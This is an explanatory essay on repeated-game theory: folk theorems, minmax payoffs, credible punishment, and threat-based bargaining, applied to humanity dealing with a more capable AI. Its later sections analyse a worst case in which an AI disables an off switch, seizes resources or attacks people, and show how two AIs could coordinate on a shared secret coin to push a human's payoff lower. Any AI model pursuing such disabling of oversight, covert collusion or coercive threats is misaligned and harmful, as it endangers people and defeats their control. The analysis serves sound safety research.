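# Humans' minmax payoff and what cooperation with a more powerful AI would guarantee

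## What do folk theorems say about repeated games?

Folk theorems are results in game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's outcome depends on what the others do. They concern repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice again and again. Roughly, patient parties in such a game can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including cooperation even when each cares only about itself, because each can make its future behaviour depend on how the others behave now.

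Folk theorems appeal to people worried about advanced AI because they suggest a way to get cooperation without making the AI kind. Even an entirely selfish AI that was much more capable than we are might keep its bargains if it had to deal with humans repeatedly, since breaking one would lose it the benefit of all the later ones. In the slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives the underlying result in its most hopeful form, that sufficiently patient players can always sustain cooperation in any game.

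Folk theorems show that cooperation can be sustained, but they guarantee each player only its minmax value, which is the most it can get when all the others try to minimize its payoff. A stable outcome can give a player far more than this or only slightly more.

### A human, an AI and two choices each

A small example shows how this works. In each round, a human either works or withholds work, and an AI either shares what is available or takes it. They choose at the same time. The table lists the human's payoff first, then the AI's.

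| | AI shares | AI takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Human works** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Human withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A payoff measures how good a result is for a party by its own standards. These numbers are invented and based on the human and the AI being equally powerful, which makes the human's position look better than it is.

Game theorists call the single round the stage game. Suppose the two play it only once. If the AI shares, the human gets 5 by withholding and 3 by working. If the AI takes, the human gets 1 by withholding and 0 by working. So the human withholds, no matter what it expects the AI to do. The AI's payoffs follow the same pattern, so the AI takes. Both end up with 1, although working and sharing would have given each of them 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium is Withhold/Take, which means this is the only pair of strategies where neither player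 can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

In a repeated game, the two players play the same round over and over, with no fixed end. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) defines a strategy as a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of play, including histories that never occur. The players weigh later rounds against the present one using a discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in the next round counts as β now, in the round after that as β², and so on. A player with β near 1 is patient. β can also represent the probability that there will be a next round. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − β turns it into an average per round, so a payoff of 3 in every round counts as 3.

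Suppose both players adopt the following plan. Work and share in every round, for as long as both have always done so. If anyone ever departs from this, withhold and take forever after. (Game theorists call it the grim trigger.) An AI that keeps to the plan averages 3. An AI that takes while the human is working gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which averages

5(1 − β) + β = 5 − 4β.

Sharing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4β, which means β is at least 1/2. The same condition holds for the human. So two entirely selfish players who give the next round at least half the weight of this one can keep up Work/Share indefinitely, and neither has any reason to cheat.

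This is the hopeful claim in miniature, and it holds up. The arithmetic contains no term for goodwill.

### How much range the theorem leaves

What is the worst the AI could do to the human in this game, if it cared about nothing else? If it shares, the human can withhold and get 5. If it takes, the human's best reply is again to withhold, and that brings 1. Taking is therefore the AI's most damaging choice. Randomising would not hurt the human more, because any chance of sharing only raises what the human gets by withholding. The human's minmax value is 1. The same steps give 1 for the AI. In symbols, a player's minmax value is

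min (over what the others do) of max (over what the player does) of the player's payoff.

There are refinements of this definition that can move the number, though not in this game.

Folk theorems also use feasible payoffs, which are the combinations of average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce. The payoffs in the table's four cells are feasible, and so is every weighted average of them. For example, if the human always works while the AI shares in half the rounds and takes in the other half, the human averages 1.5 and the AI averages 4. A payoff is individually rational for a player if it is at least that player's minmax value.

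According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than its minmax value can be the outcome of an equilibrium.

In the Work/Share game, that allows a wide range of outcomes. In the human's best case, the AI shares in every round and the human works in only one round out of three. The human then averages (3 + 5 + 5)/3, about 4.33, and the AI gets exactly 1. If the AI gets slightly more than that, the arrangement can be an equilibrium. So can the reverse, in which the human works in every round, the AI shares in slightly more than one round out of three, and the human averages a little over 1. The human's equilibrium payoff can therefore be anywhere from just above 1 to just below 4.33, including the equal outcome of 3 each.

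In one of the bad cases, a public lottery before each round tells the AI to share with a probability of 40 percent and to take otherwise, while the human works regardless. The human averages 1.2 and the AI averages 4.2. Any departure sets off Withhold/Take forever. The human gains most by departing in a sharing round, when withholding would bring 5 instead of 3. Losing 0.2 in every later round is enough to deter this once β reaches 10/11, or about 0.91. The AI can also gain 2 by departing, but it would lose 3.2 in every later round, so a β of about 0.39 is enough to deter it. A patient human will therefore keep working under a deal that leaves it only 0.2 better off than no deal, just as it would under the even split. The theorem covers both arrangements and gives no reason to expect one over the other.

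### Why no equilibrium falls below the floor

The result has two halves, and it helps to keep them apart, since they rest on quite different arguments.

The lower half is that no equilibrium gives a player less than its minmax value. In any equilibrium of the repeated game, the AI's strategy and the history so far determine the odds of each action the AI might take next. The human could play its best reply to those odds in every round, ignoring the future. By the definition of the minmax value, a best reply always gives the human at least 1, so this short-sighted plan averages at least 1. If a supposed equilibrium gave the human 0.8, the human would do better by switching to the short-sighted plan, so it would not be an equilibrium.

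In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986) state in a single sentence, beginning "Clearly", that every player gets at least their minmax payoff in any equilibrium, whether or not the game is repeated. The result does not depend on how patient the players are. In the Work/Share game, the human does not even need to anticipate the AI's actions, because withholding in every round secures at least 1 whatever the AI does.

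This half of the theorem is as well established as anything in game theory, but how much it should reassure humans depends on their minmax payoff. The proof would be the same if that payoff were 0.01.

### Why almost anything above it can last

Folk theorems also show that patient players can sustain nearly any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs. The proofs depend on threats to punish players who deviate, and the research on these theorems has largely been about making those threats credible.

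The folk theorem got its name because the idea circulated among game theorists, like folklore, before anyone could claim it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for that year's economics prize, several game theorists of the 1950s conjectured that rational players should manage to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that went on long enough. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1956 that many agreements hold only because the parties see that cheating would lose them future agreements worth more than the gain. Robert Aumann published a precise and general proof in 1959, which also covered groups of players who deviate together, so the common claim that the result was unpublished is only half right.

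The simplest proof uses permanent punishment. It starts with any target payoffs that give every player more than its minmax value, and a pattern of play that produces them. Everyone follows the pattern, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax value forever. If β is close enough to 1, the loss from this punishment outweighs anything the player could gain by deviating in a single round.

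Holding a player to their minmax payoff can also lower the punishers' payoffs, so once someone has deviated, the punishers might prefer not to punish. A clever player would ignore a threat that the punishers would not want to carry out. Game theorists therefore require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies are best replies to each other after every possible history, including those in which someone has already deviated.

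Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, found an easy way around the difficulty. After a deviation, everyone returns permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. No player gains by being the only one to leave a Nash equilibrium, so the threat is credible. Friedman claimed only that the result was a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that his strategies also pass the stricter test. The grim trigger in the Work/Share game is an example of this construction. Friedman's theorem covers only payoffs that beat the stage-game equilibrium for every player. In the Work/Share game, this excludes no payoffs above the minmax values, because Withhold/Take gives each player 1 and the minmax values are also 1. In many games, though, the stage-game equilibrium gives players well above their minmax values, and the theorem does not cover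 the payoffs in between.

The next step came from *Long-term competition* (Aumann and Shapley 1994, dating from 1976) and from Ariel Rubinstein's papers of 1976 and 1979, which studied players who do not discount the future. If a player deviates, the others hold it to its minmax value just long enough to wipe out its gain, and then everyone returns to the original pattern. Anyone who shirks the punishing is punished next, for longer, and so is anyone who shirks that punishment. Because the players care equally about all rounds, the punishments can keep getting longer without limit, and every payoff combination above the minmax floor becomes a subgame-perfect outcome.

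With discounting, enforcing each punishment by threatening a longer one can fail, as Fudenberg and Maskin showed with a small game. Each of two players chooses a mild or a harsh action. If both are mild, each gets 1. If both are harsh, each gets −1. If only one is harsh, that player gets −2 and the mild one gets 0. A player can always secure at least 0 by being mild, so both minmax values are 0. But to hold the other player to 0, the punisher has to be harsh and gets −2 each round. The punisher will accept this only under threat of a longer punishment, which in turn has to be enforced by the threat of one longer still. When the discount factor β is below 1, distant rounds count for too little, and at some point no punishment is long enough to enforce the one before it.

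Their solution for two players is that after any deviation, both punish each other at the same time for a set number of rounds, then return to the original pattern. If either stops punishing early, the count starts again. Each player accepts the low payoffs during punishment because completing it is the only way back to the higher payoffs of the original pattern.

In the Work/Share game, this replaces permanent retaliation with a much shorter punishment. A player who cheats gains 2 once, then loses 2 in each round of Withhold/Take. One round of punishment is never enough, because the loss comes a round later and so counts for less than the gain. Two rounds are enough when β + β² is at least 1, which requires β to be about 0.62 or more. After someone cheats, the players could spend two rounds getting 1 each and then go back to working and sharing.

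Three or more players cannot always punish one another at the same time, so Fudenberg and Maskin used a different method. The others hold the deviator to its minmax value for long enough to cancel its gain, and afterwards each punisher gets a slightly higher average payoff as a reward. This requires a game in which players can reward one without rewarding all. The requirement fails, for example, when three players each get 1 if all of them pick the same one of two options, and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by picking different options, so the minmax value is 0. But every subgame-perfect equilibrium pays each player at least 1/4, because all three always get the same payoff and nobody can reward the punishers separately.

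So the claim that patient players can always cooperate in any game is close to right for two players but needs this qualification for more. It also fails in this game if both sides know which round is the last. The AI takes in that round, since nothing comes after it. The human then has nothing to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the outcome is Withhold/Take throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a small doubt about the other player's rationality can prevent this, but it allows the same wide range of outcomes as before.

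The players must also be unable to leave for new partners. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) studies anonymous players who can leave a partner and start again with someone new. A cheat can then leave each partner before the partner retaliates. Cooperation survives only if every new partnership begins with some unrewarding rounds, which deter players from starting over. An AI that could leave for a new group of humans under a new name would be in the cheat's position.

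### The theorems take no side between good and bad outcomes

Repeating a game can lead to worse outcomes as well as better ones, though people tend to cite folk theorems to explain cooperation.

In the game of mild and harsh actions, for example, being mild is the better choice whatever the other player does. Two players who ignored the future would both be mild and get 1 each in every round. But suppose a public lottery determines when both players must be harsh, which happens in a random quarter of the rounds, and they must be mild in the rest. Each then averages 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. If anyone disobeys, both must be harsh in the next round regardless of the lottery, and in the round after that if anyone disobeys again.

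A player whom the lottery tells to be harsh could save itself 1 by being mild, but the next round would then bring −1 instead of an expected 0.5. At a β of 0.9, that loss of 1.5 counts as 1.35, so obeying is better. The same calculation holds in the punishment round. Two perfectly rational and fairly patient players therefore regularly hurt themselves and each other, and they end up with half of what they would have had by ignoring the future. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, just as Work/Share is, and concern for future payoffs sustains both.

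In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) prove a related folk theorem for a world where many people and programs act on the advice of a few large language models. The players are the companies or systems that give the advice, and each one's payoff is the combined payoff of its clients. The authors make the strong assumption that clients do as they are told, and they present the work as theory about a possible future. They prove that for any feasible payoffs strictly above every adviser's minmax value, there are strategies that come as close as one likes to those payoffs and from which no adviser can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating, once β is high enough.

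Their example is a heist with a planner, a burglar and a driver. Investigators question all three, and each names one of the other two. If each suspect is named once, the evidence is inconclusive and all go free, with a payoff of 0. If two of them name the third, the third loses 2.1 and the other two gain 1 each for their help. Three advisers each guide 80 percent of the clients in one role and 10 percent in each of the other two.

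Going free is not stable in a single round, because an adviser can do better by telling some of its clients to point the finger differently and collect the reward. It becomes stable when the game is repeated. The other two advisers can together hold the payoff of the one that mostly guides planners to at most about −0.59. That is well below the 0 it gets from going free, and the threat of such punishment deters all the advisers from deviating.

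The hard part of the proof is working out whom to punish. Each adviser sees whom the clients in each role named, and how often, but not which adviser each client had. If one percent too many burglars name the planner, any of the three advisers could be responsible. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, had addressed a version of this problem. They proved a folk theorem for players who see only noisy public results, as long as the players can behave in ways that make each player's cheating statistically distinguishable from any other's. Shaki and colleagues solve their version by putting one adviser at a time under review. The adviser under review secretly makes occasional test moves that disturb the pattern. If someone else is also cheating, the two disturbances eventually coincide and add up to more than the adviser under review could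 have caused alone. This clears that adviser, and the review moves on to the next. If instead there are too many disturbances, the others punish the adviser under review.

Every conviction lowers the three suspects' combined payoff by 0.1, so a payoff of 0 for everyone gives them the highest total they can get. The suspects have cooperated well, but they have done it by covering up what happened. The investigators and whoever lost the money have no payoffs in the game, so the theorem guarantees them nothing.

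## Is the minmax value really the least a player can end up with?

With two players, no equilibrium gives either of them less than their minmax value. With three or more, the least a player could get can be lower or higher than the minmax value, because the standard definition leaves out factors that affect it. These differences don't appear in the Work/Share game, because the human can withhold in every round and get at least 1 no matter who moves first or how the AI chooses.

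### Moving first and moving second

In matching pennies, a human and an AI each put down a coin showing heads or tails. The AI wins if the coins match, and the human wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

Suppose neither of them can randomise. If the AI has to commit itself and the human then replies, the human wins every time, so the human's minmax value is 1. If the human has to commit and the AI replies, the human gets 0. Game theorists call what a player can secure when it moves first its maxmin value:

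max (over what the player does) of min (over what the others do) of the player's payoff.

The maxmin value can never be higher than the minmax value, because a player who moves second can ignore what it has seen and do whatever it would have done if it had moved first. But the maxmin value can be much lower. A human who relied on the minmax value of 1 here would be badly misled, because no choice of coin guarantees them more than 0.

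Randomising closes the gap between the maxmin and minmax values. If the human shows heads with probability p, and the AI knows p but not how the coin will fall, the AI can hold the human to p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The human does best with p = 1/2, which secures 1/2. If the AI favours heads or tails, the human can exploit that, so the lowest payoff the AI can hold the human to is also 1/2. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values are equal in every two-player game with finitely many actions, once both players can randomise.

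Textbooks usually state his theorem for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but it applies to minmax values in any two-player game. To work out the human's minmax value, we imagine an AI that cares only about hurting the human, and the game against that AI is zero-sum. So a human facing one AI can secure that value without knowing what the AI will do. The Alignment Forum post *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* recommends the maxmin strategy on similar grounds, for players who expect their opponents to have accurate beliefs about them.

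A punisher that has to randomise is hard to monitor. The other players can see which action it took, but not whether it tossed a fair coin first, so it could favour the action that gave it a higher payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin dealt with this by adjusting the punisher's later rewards to the actions it took. Punishers can therefore threaten a player with a payoff as low as the randomised minmax value (1/2 in matching pennies), which is often lower than the value without randomising.

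### Two AIs with a shared secret

In one game, two AIs play against one human, and all three pick the letter A or B at the same time. The human gets 0 if both AIs pick the same letter as the human, and 1 otherwise.

If the AIs can't randomise, the human's minmax value is 1, because a human who knows both picks can always avoid matching both. Suppose instead that the AIs randomise independently, picking A with probabilities x and y. They then catch the human with probability xy if the human picks A, and (1 − x)(1 − y) if the human picks B. The human picks whichever is safer. The product of these probabilities is at most 1/16, because x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are each at most 1/4, so the smaller probability is at most 1/4. The AIs reach 1/4 by each tossing a fair coin, so the human's minmax value is 3/4.

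But the AIs could share a single coin toss that the human can't see and use it to choose the same letter. They then catch the human half the time, whichever letter the human picks, which holds the human to 1/2. The AIs can't do any better, because the human can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a fair coin.

Von Neumann's theorem fails for independent AIs, since the human can secure only 1/2 but the AIs can push the human no lower than 3/4. If the two AIs share a secret coin, they are effectively one player and the theorem applies again. Fudenberg and Maskin mentioned in a footnote that secretly coordinated punishers might push a player's payoff lower, then ruled out the possibility, as did the rest of the literature. That was reasonable for economists studying separate firms, but it is less reasonable for AI systems that can exchange private messages or run the same code from the same random seed.

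Punishers can sometimes get such a coin just by playing the game. Gossner and Hörner (2010), in *When is the lowest equilibrium payoff in a repeated game*, found the conditions under which a player's lowest equilibrium payoff equals its minmax value whatever payoffs the game has. An earlier version, *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game* (2006), presents the same game with a different story, in which two lovers try to meet at a bridge or a cottage and a chaperone tries to be wherever they are.

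If all three players see every move and nothing else, the AIs can't build up a secret, and the human's floor stays at 3/4. But that floor isn't guaranteed just because the human sees every move. In one of Gossner and Hörner's examples, translated to the letters game, the human sees both AIs' picks perfectly. The AIs' signals about the human's pick are pure noise, but both AIs receive the same noise. They can use this shared randomness to coordinate and hold the human to 1/2.

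In another example, all three learn only whether the AIs' picks agreed. Each AI can then work out the other's pick from its own, while the human can't work out either. So the AIs can pick at random in odd rounds, and in even rounds both repeat the first AI's pick from the previous round. They catch the human a quarter of the time in odd rounds and half the time in even rounds, so the human's average payoff is 5/8.

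Roughly, the minmax value is the true floor on a player's payoff if, from the player's point of view, the others' information always looks statistically independent. Small departures from independence can add up. If the AIs share even a faint signal and the human observes nothing, they can spend a long time turning that signal into one reliable coin toss, and then act on it forever. Gossner and Hörner showed that the floor stays close to the minmax value at every β if the information is nearly independent and the human's observations are good enough to tell the others' actions apart statistically. The time the human needs to detect which plan the AIs have agreed on is then short compared with the time they need to agree on a new one.

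### When punishing costs too much

There are also games in which no equilibrium gives a player as little as the minmax value. One reason is that the players may be too impatient to carry out a punishment that hurts them.

In the game of mild and harsh actions, each player's minmax value is 0, and two mild players get 1 each. Being harsh lowers a player's payoff by at least 1 in that round, whatever the other does. The future reward for accepting this loss is at most 1, the difference between the best average payoff in the game, 1, and the worst punishment, 0. So a player will be harsh only if 1 − β ≤ β, which requires β to be at least 1/2. If β is lower, nobody is ever harsh in any equilibrium, and both players get 1 in every round.

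At β = 1/2, the lowest equilibrium payoff drops straight from 1 to 0. In that equilibrium, the players are harsh for one round and mild forever after, and they start again if anyone disobeys. This averages −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, and disobeying also brings 0, so nobody gains by it. For higher β, the lowest payoff stays at 0 if a public lottery decides after each harsh round whether to stop. The probability of stopping has to be exactly (1 − β)/β, so the players need to know β. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) instead requires strategies that are best replies for all high enough β at once. Under this requirement, a folk theorem still holds when everyone sees every move, but only with a suitably redefined minmax value.

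So a more patient opponent isn't always good for the human. Patience makes cooperation possible, but it also makes credible the punishments that lower the AI's own payoff. Impatience raises the human's floor only if the AI's worst punishment is something the AI would rather not do. In the Work/Share game impatience offers no protection, because a short-sighted AI would take anyway, and the floor is 1 for every β.

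### Punishers who share the victim's interests

The lowest equilibrium payoff is also above the minmax value in Fudenberg and Maskin's game, where three players each get 1 if they all pick the same one of two options and 0 otherwise. The minmax value is 0, but every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player at least 1/4.

Each player picks the first option with some probability. Of three probabilities, at least two must lie on the same side of 1/2, so at least two players lean the same way (or don't lean at all). The remaining player can pick the option they favour, and all three then agree with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Call the lowest subgame-perfect payoff a. Whatever happens after the deviation, the future is worth at least a, so this player can get at least (1 − β)/4 + βa. An equilibrium that pays a has to match that:

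a ≥ (1 − β)/4 + βa, which means a ≥ 1/4.

The player who spoils the punishment needs no goodwill towards the victim, only the same payoffs.

Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, replaced the minmax value with an effective minmax value that allows for this. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give the definition. Two players have equivalent utilities if one's payoff is always a positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. A player's effective minmax value is then

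min (over everyone's actions) of max (over one switch of action, by the player or by anyone with equivalent utilities) of the player's payoff.

The punishment has to keep the victim's payoff low even if one player with the same interests as the victim changes their action to help. In the three-player game, the effective minmax value is 1/4. If players share the same β, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a player less than their effective minmax value, and patient players can sustain every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each of them more than that.

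An AI ally whose payoffs were exactly a rescaled copy of the human's would raise the human's floor. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, proved that the ordinary folk theorem holds as long as no two players have equivalent utilities. So if the ally's payoffs differed even slightly from a rescaled copy, it would not raise the floor once the players were patient enough, because the others could then find some way to reward the ally separately from the human.

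With a single human and a single AI, the correction changes nothing about which outcomes are possible. If their utilities aren't equivalent, the effective and ordinary values are the same. If they are equivalent, each player's own minmax value already protects the other, as an example in Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, illustrates. Both players always get the same payoff:

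| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3 | 1 |
| **Down** | 2 | 0 |

The row player's minmax value is 1, because the column player can choose Right, and the row player's best reply, Up, brings 1. The column player's is 2, because even if the row player chooses Down, which is worst for the column player, Left brings 2. Since the two players' payoffs are always equal, the row player can't average less than 2 either. Wen's definition gives 2 for both players, which corrects the row player's value without changing the set of possible outcomes.

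Yoon studies players who move at different times and are stuck with their last action in between. If the two players in this table take turns, the least each can end up with rises to 3. Starting from Down/Right, the row player can switch to Up, the column player then switches to Left, and neither wants to leave. The guarantee is weaker when players' interests differ. If only one player can move in each round and no two players have equivalent utilities, Yoon's lower bound on a player's payoff is only its maxmin value without randomising.

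### When one side is more patient

So far all players have had the same β. If their patience differs, they can trade over time, with the impatient player getting its benefits early and the patient one later. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) studied this, and Fujishige and Chen (2013) built on their work to show that in almost all two-player games with unequal patience, a longer horizon expands the set of feasible payoffs.

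The Work/Share game shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the human's β is 0.92 and the AI's is 0.99. For the first eight rounds, the AI shares while the human withholds, so the human gets 5 a round and the AI gets 0. They then switch to the earlier lottery deal, in which the AI shares 40 percent of the time, the human averages 1.2 a round and the AI averages 4.2. If either departs from the plan, the human withholds and the AI takes in every round from then on.

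With each player's payoffs discounted at its own rate, the human averages about 3.05 and the AI about 3.88. Both prefer this to working and sharing forever, which gives them 3 each. If they were equally patient, no mixture of the table's four cells could give both of them this much. The arrangement is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But from round nine on, the human gets only 0.2 more than its floor. The human's average is this high mostly because it gives so little weight to its own future, so the average is poor evidence that the deal is fair.

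Unequal patience doesn't lower the ordinary minmax floor, because a player can always play its best short-sighted reply, whatever β the others have. But *On effective minimax payoffs and unequal discounting* (Chen, 2008) shows that when patience differs, a player's equilibrium payoff can fall strictly below its effective minmax value. This can happen because two players with identical payoffs in each round but different patience disagree about which sequences of rounds are better, and others can use that disagreement to reward one of them for punishing the other.

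### How hard is the floor to calculate?

With two players, a computer can find minmax values quickly by linear programming. It calculates the probabilities for the AI's actions that make the human's best average payoff as low as possible. With two independent punishers, the human's average payoff depends on products of the punishers' probabilities, as it did with x and y in the letters game, so the problem is no longer linear.

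In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) proved that closely approximating minmax values in three-player games is NP-hard. No known method avoids enormous running times on the hardest large cases, and most computer scientists doubt there is one. They also showed that finding an equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is, in general, at least as hard as finding one in a single-round game with two players. Using the folk theorem means working out the threats and then choosing any outcome above them, and with three or more players the threats may be infeasible to compute. These results concern the worst cases, and the letters game took only a few lines of algebra. The calculation is also linear again if the punishers share a secret coin, because they then count as one player.

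With only two players, the difficulty is computing a best reply. Dargaj and Simonsen showed that in any two-player game where a player can get more than its minmax value, its opponent can follow a computer program that has a best reply, but no program can compute that reply. They assume players care only about their long-run average payoff. A human facing such an AI may miss out on gains but can still guarantee their minmax value, because the maxmin strategy doesn't depend on the AI's program.

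### What exactly is guaranteed?

If both sides can randomise, a human facing one AI, or several AIs that act as one, gets at least its minmax value on average in every Nash equilibrium, for every β. The human can secure the same amount against a malicious or mistaken AI by playing its maxmin strategy in every round. This requires that the round stays the same each time, that the human knows its own options and payoffs, and that the AI can't foresee the human's random choices. A fully predictable human can count only on the maxmin value without randomising, which is 0 in matching pennies. For players with limited complexity, the floor of the repeated game need not match that of the single round, as *limits of correlation* notes.

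With three or more players, a player can count on getting at least its minmax value only if the others share no information that it lacks. Otherwise it can count only on its maxmin value, which in the letters game was 1/2, compared with a minmax value of 3/4. The higher minimum in Wen's definition requires subgame-perfect play, equal patience and another player with exactly equivalent payoffs.

These guarantees all concern expected averages. Rasmusen points out that some equilibria include rounds that give a player less than its minmax value. In the lottery deal, for instance, the human gets 0 in 60 percent of rounds. But at any point that equilibrium play reaches, the human's expected average payoff over the remaining rounds can't be below its minmax value, because the human would then do better by switching to short-sighted replies.

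The guarantee also applies only to players. If "the human" in these games stands for humanity as a whole, the guarantee sets a floor on whatever total or average the payoffs measure, and an individual person could get much less.

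## What could humanity secure if an advanced AI did its worst?

If we treat humanity, for now, as one player and an advanced AI as the other, humanity's minmax value depends only on what each side can do, not on what the AI wants.

If an advanced AI did its worst, people could rely only on what they could do without its consent. They could grow food and make things with whatever land and equipment they still held. They could hide, defend themselves, refuse to work for the AI, or switch it off. The AI might seize land, outbid people for energy, cut off their power and water, or kill them.

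The minmax value counts only the human payoff, so a human action that merely hurts the AI does not raise it. Refusing to work is useful in bargaining, but it raises the minmax value only if the AI can't keep up its attack without human labour. An off switch would raise the value greatly if humans could use it after anything the AI did. The worst case would then be roughly life before the AI, minus any damage the AI did before someone used the switch. But if the AI can disable the switch first, its worst action includes doing so, and the switch adds nothing to the minmax value.

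Hiding works only if the AI can't guess where people will go. Suppose they can shelter in any one of ten places and the AI can attack only one. If they choose at random, they escape nine times out of ten, but if the AI can predict their choice, they never escape. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) relies on the same kind of unpredictability to prove that, under certain conditions, no AI could be superhuman. In the proof, one person represents all of humanity, reads the AI's source code and picks the best reply to it, while the AI can't predict what that person will do. The human then comes out ahead in a game where the pot grows each time a player declines to stop. Ismail acknowledges that the proof fails if the AI can model the person's brain well enough to predict their choices.

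Giving the AI a new option can lower the human's minmax value but can never raise it. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) gives an example with two people. Ravi wants Sona's car, which cost her $500 and is worth $900 to him. If he doesn't buy it, she neither gains nor loses, so her minmax value is 0. Then Ravi gets a gun and demands the car for free. Sona loses $500 if she hands it over and $1,000 if she refuses, so her minmax value falls to −500.

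The legal system can make Ravi go back to buying the car. Buying it for Sona's asking price of $600 brings him $300 and robbery brings him $900, so an expected punishment worth more than $600 would deter him. But this doesn't restore Sona's minmax value, because Ravi still has the gun and the minmax value ignores any punishment he would face for using it.

### Life before the AI, a breakdown and an attack

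The minmax value is easy to confuse with two other benchmarks. The pre-AI baseline is how well off humans were before the AI existed. The disagreement point is what each side gets if bargaining fails. In the simplest case, dealings stop and the AI pursues its own projects, competing with humans for land, energy and materials but not trying to hurt them. The minmax value is what humans could still secure if the AI did them as much harm as it could, giving up its own projects where necessary.

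In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) measures the baseline and the disagreement point on one scale, a human payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of all resources that humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before the AI, humans have everything and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If bargaining fails, they lose a fraction δ of that payoff, called the conflict loss. If δ is 0.9, they are left with 0.063 and would accept any offer above that. If the AI had made resources three times as productive, humans would need about 2 percent of them to reach 0.063 and a third to get back to 0.632.

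Mohseni doesn't calculate a minmax value, but it can be expressed on the same scale. If humans could keep 1 percent of resources at their old productivity whatever the AI did to them, their minmax value would be about 0.01, compared with 0.632 before the AI and 0.063 after a breakdown.

The Work/Share game doesn't show the difference between a breakdown and an attack, because the most damaging thing the AI can do in it is take, which a selfish AI would do anyway. Suppose the AI can also attack. As before, the human's payoff comes first and the numbers are invented.

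| | AI shares | AI takes | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human works** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 0.5 |
| **Human withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.5 |

A short-sighted AI would never attack, because taking always gives it a higher payoff. If cooperation broke down, the human would withhold, the AI would take, and the human would get 1 as before. But the human's minmax payoff is now 0.1, and if both players are patient, they can sustain outcomes in which the human gets only slightly more than that.

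For example, suppose the human always works, while the AI shares in one round out of fifteen on average, chosen by public lottery, and takes in the rest. The human averages 0.2 and the AI about 4.87. If either deviates, the AI attacks and the human withholds for thirty rounds, and then they return to the lottery. If the AI skips an attack, the thirty rounds start again. With β = 0.98, neither side gains by deviating at any point. The AI never attacks as long as both keep to the plan, but the human accepts a fifth of what it would get if the AI stopped dealing with it.

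### What is a threat worth?

The folk theorem allows both this arrangement and the even split. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), John Nash proposed a single solution for cases where each side can threaten the other. He used "cooperative" to mean only that the players can discuss the situation and agree on an enforceable joint plan.

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes Nash's procedure in two stages. Each player first chooses a threat, independently of the other, and the two threats fix the disagreement point. The players then settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that point. Both know how the bargaining will go, so each chooses the threat that will give it the largest final share.

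*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives a formula for the result when the players can pay each other in a common currency. Let T be the largest total payoff the two can reach together. Let D be the lead over the human that the AI can guarantee itself when it tries to widen the gap between their payoffs and the human tries to narrow it. The AI then gets (T + D)/2 and the human gets (T − D)/2.

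Sona's car is worth $400 more to Ravi than she paid for it, so T is 400. Without the gun, either of them can walk away with 0, so D is 0, each gains $200, and the price is $700. With the gun, Sona can keep Ravi's lead down to 1,000 by refusing to hand over the car, so D is 1,000. The formula then gives him 700 and her −300, so she sells him the car for $200 and he doesn't have to fire.

Sona still does better than her minmax value of −500, and in general the human gets at least as much as it can secure on its own. Suppose that amount is m. If the human plays to secure it during a breakdown, the AI can have at most T minus whatever the human gets, so the AI's lead can't exceed T − 2m. Substituting T − 2m for D gives the human at least m. However, *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) includes a game in which bargaining from Nash's threats gives one player less than a Nash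 equilibrium would.

Two players with the same minmax value can also differ in how well they can threaten. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example, shown here with a human and an AI:

| | AI picks A | AI picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Human picks first row** | 1, 2 | −1, −2 |
| **Human picks second row** | −2, −1 | 2, 1 |

Each player can secure exactly 0 by randomising, and the largest total is 3. If the AI picks A, it ends up 1 ahead of the human whatever the human does. The human has no such move, because its choice of row never changes the gap. D is therefore 1, and the AI gets 2 while the human gets 1, instead of an even split of 1.5 each.

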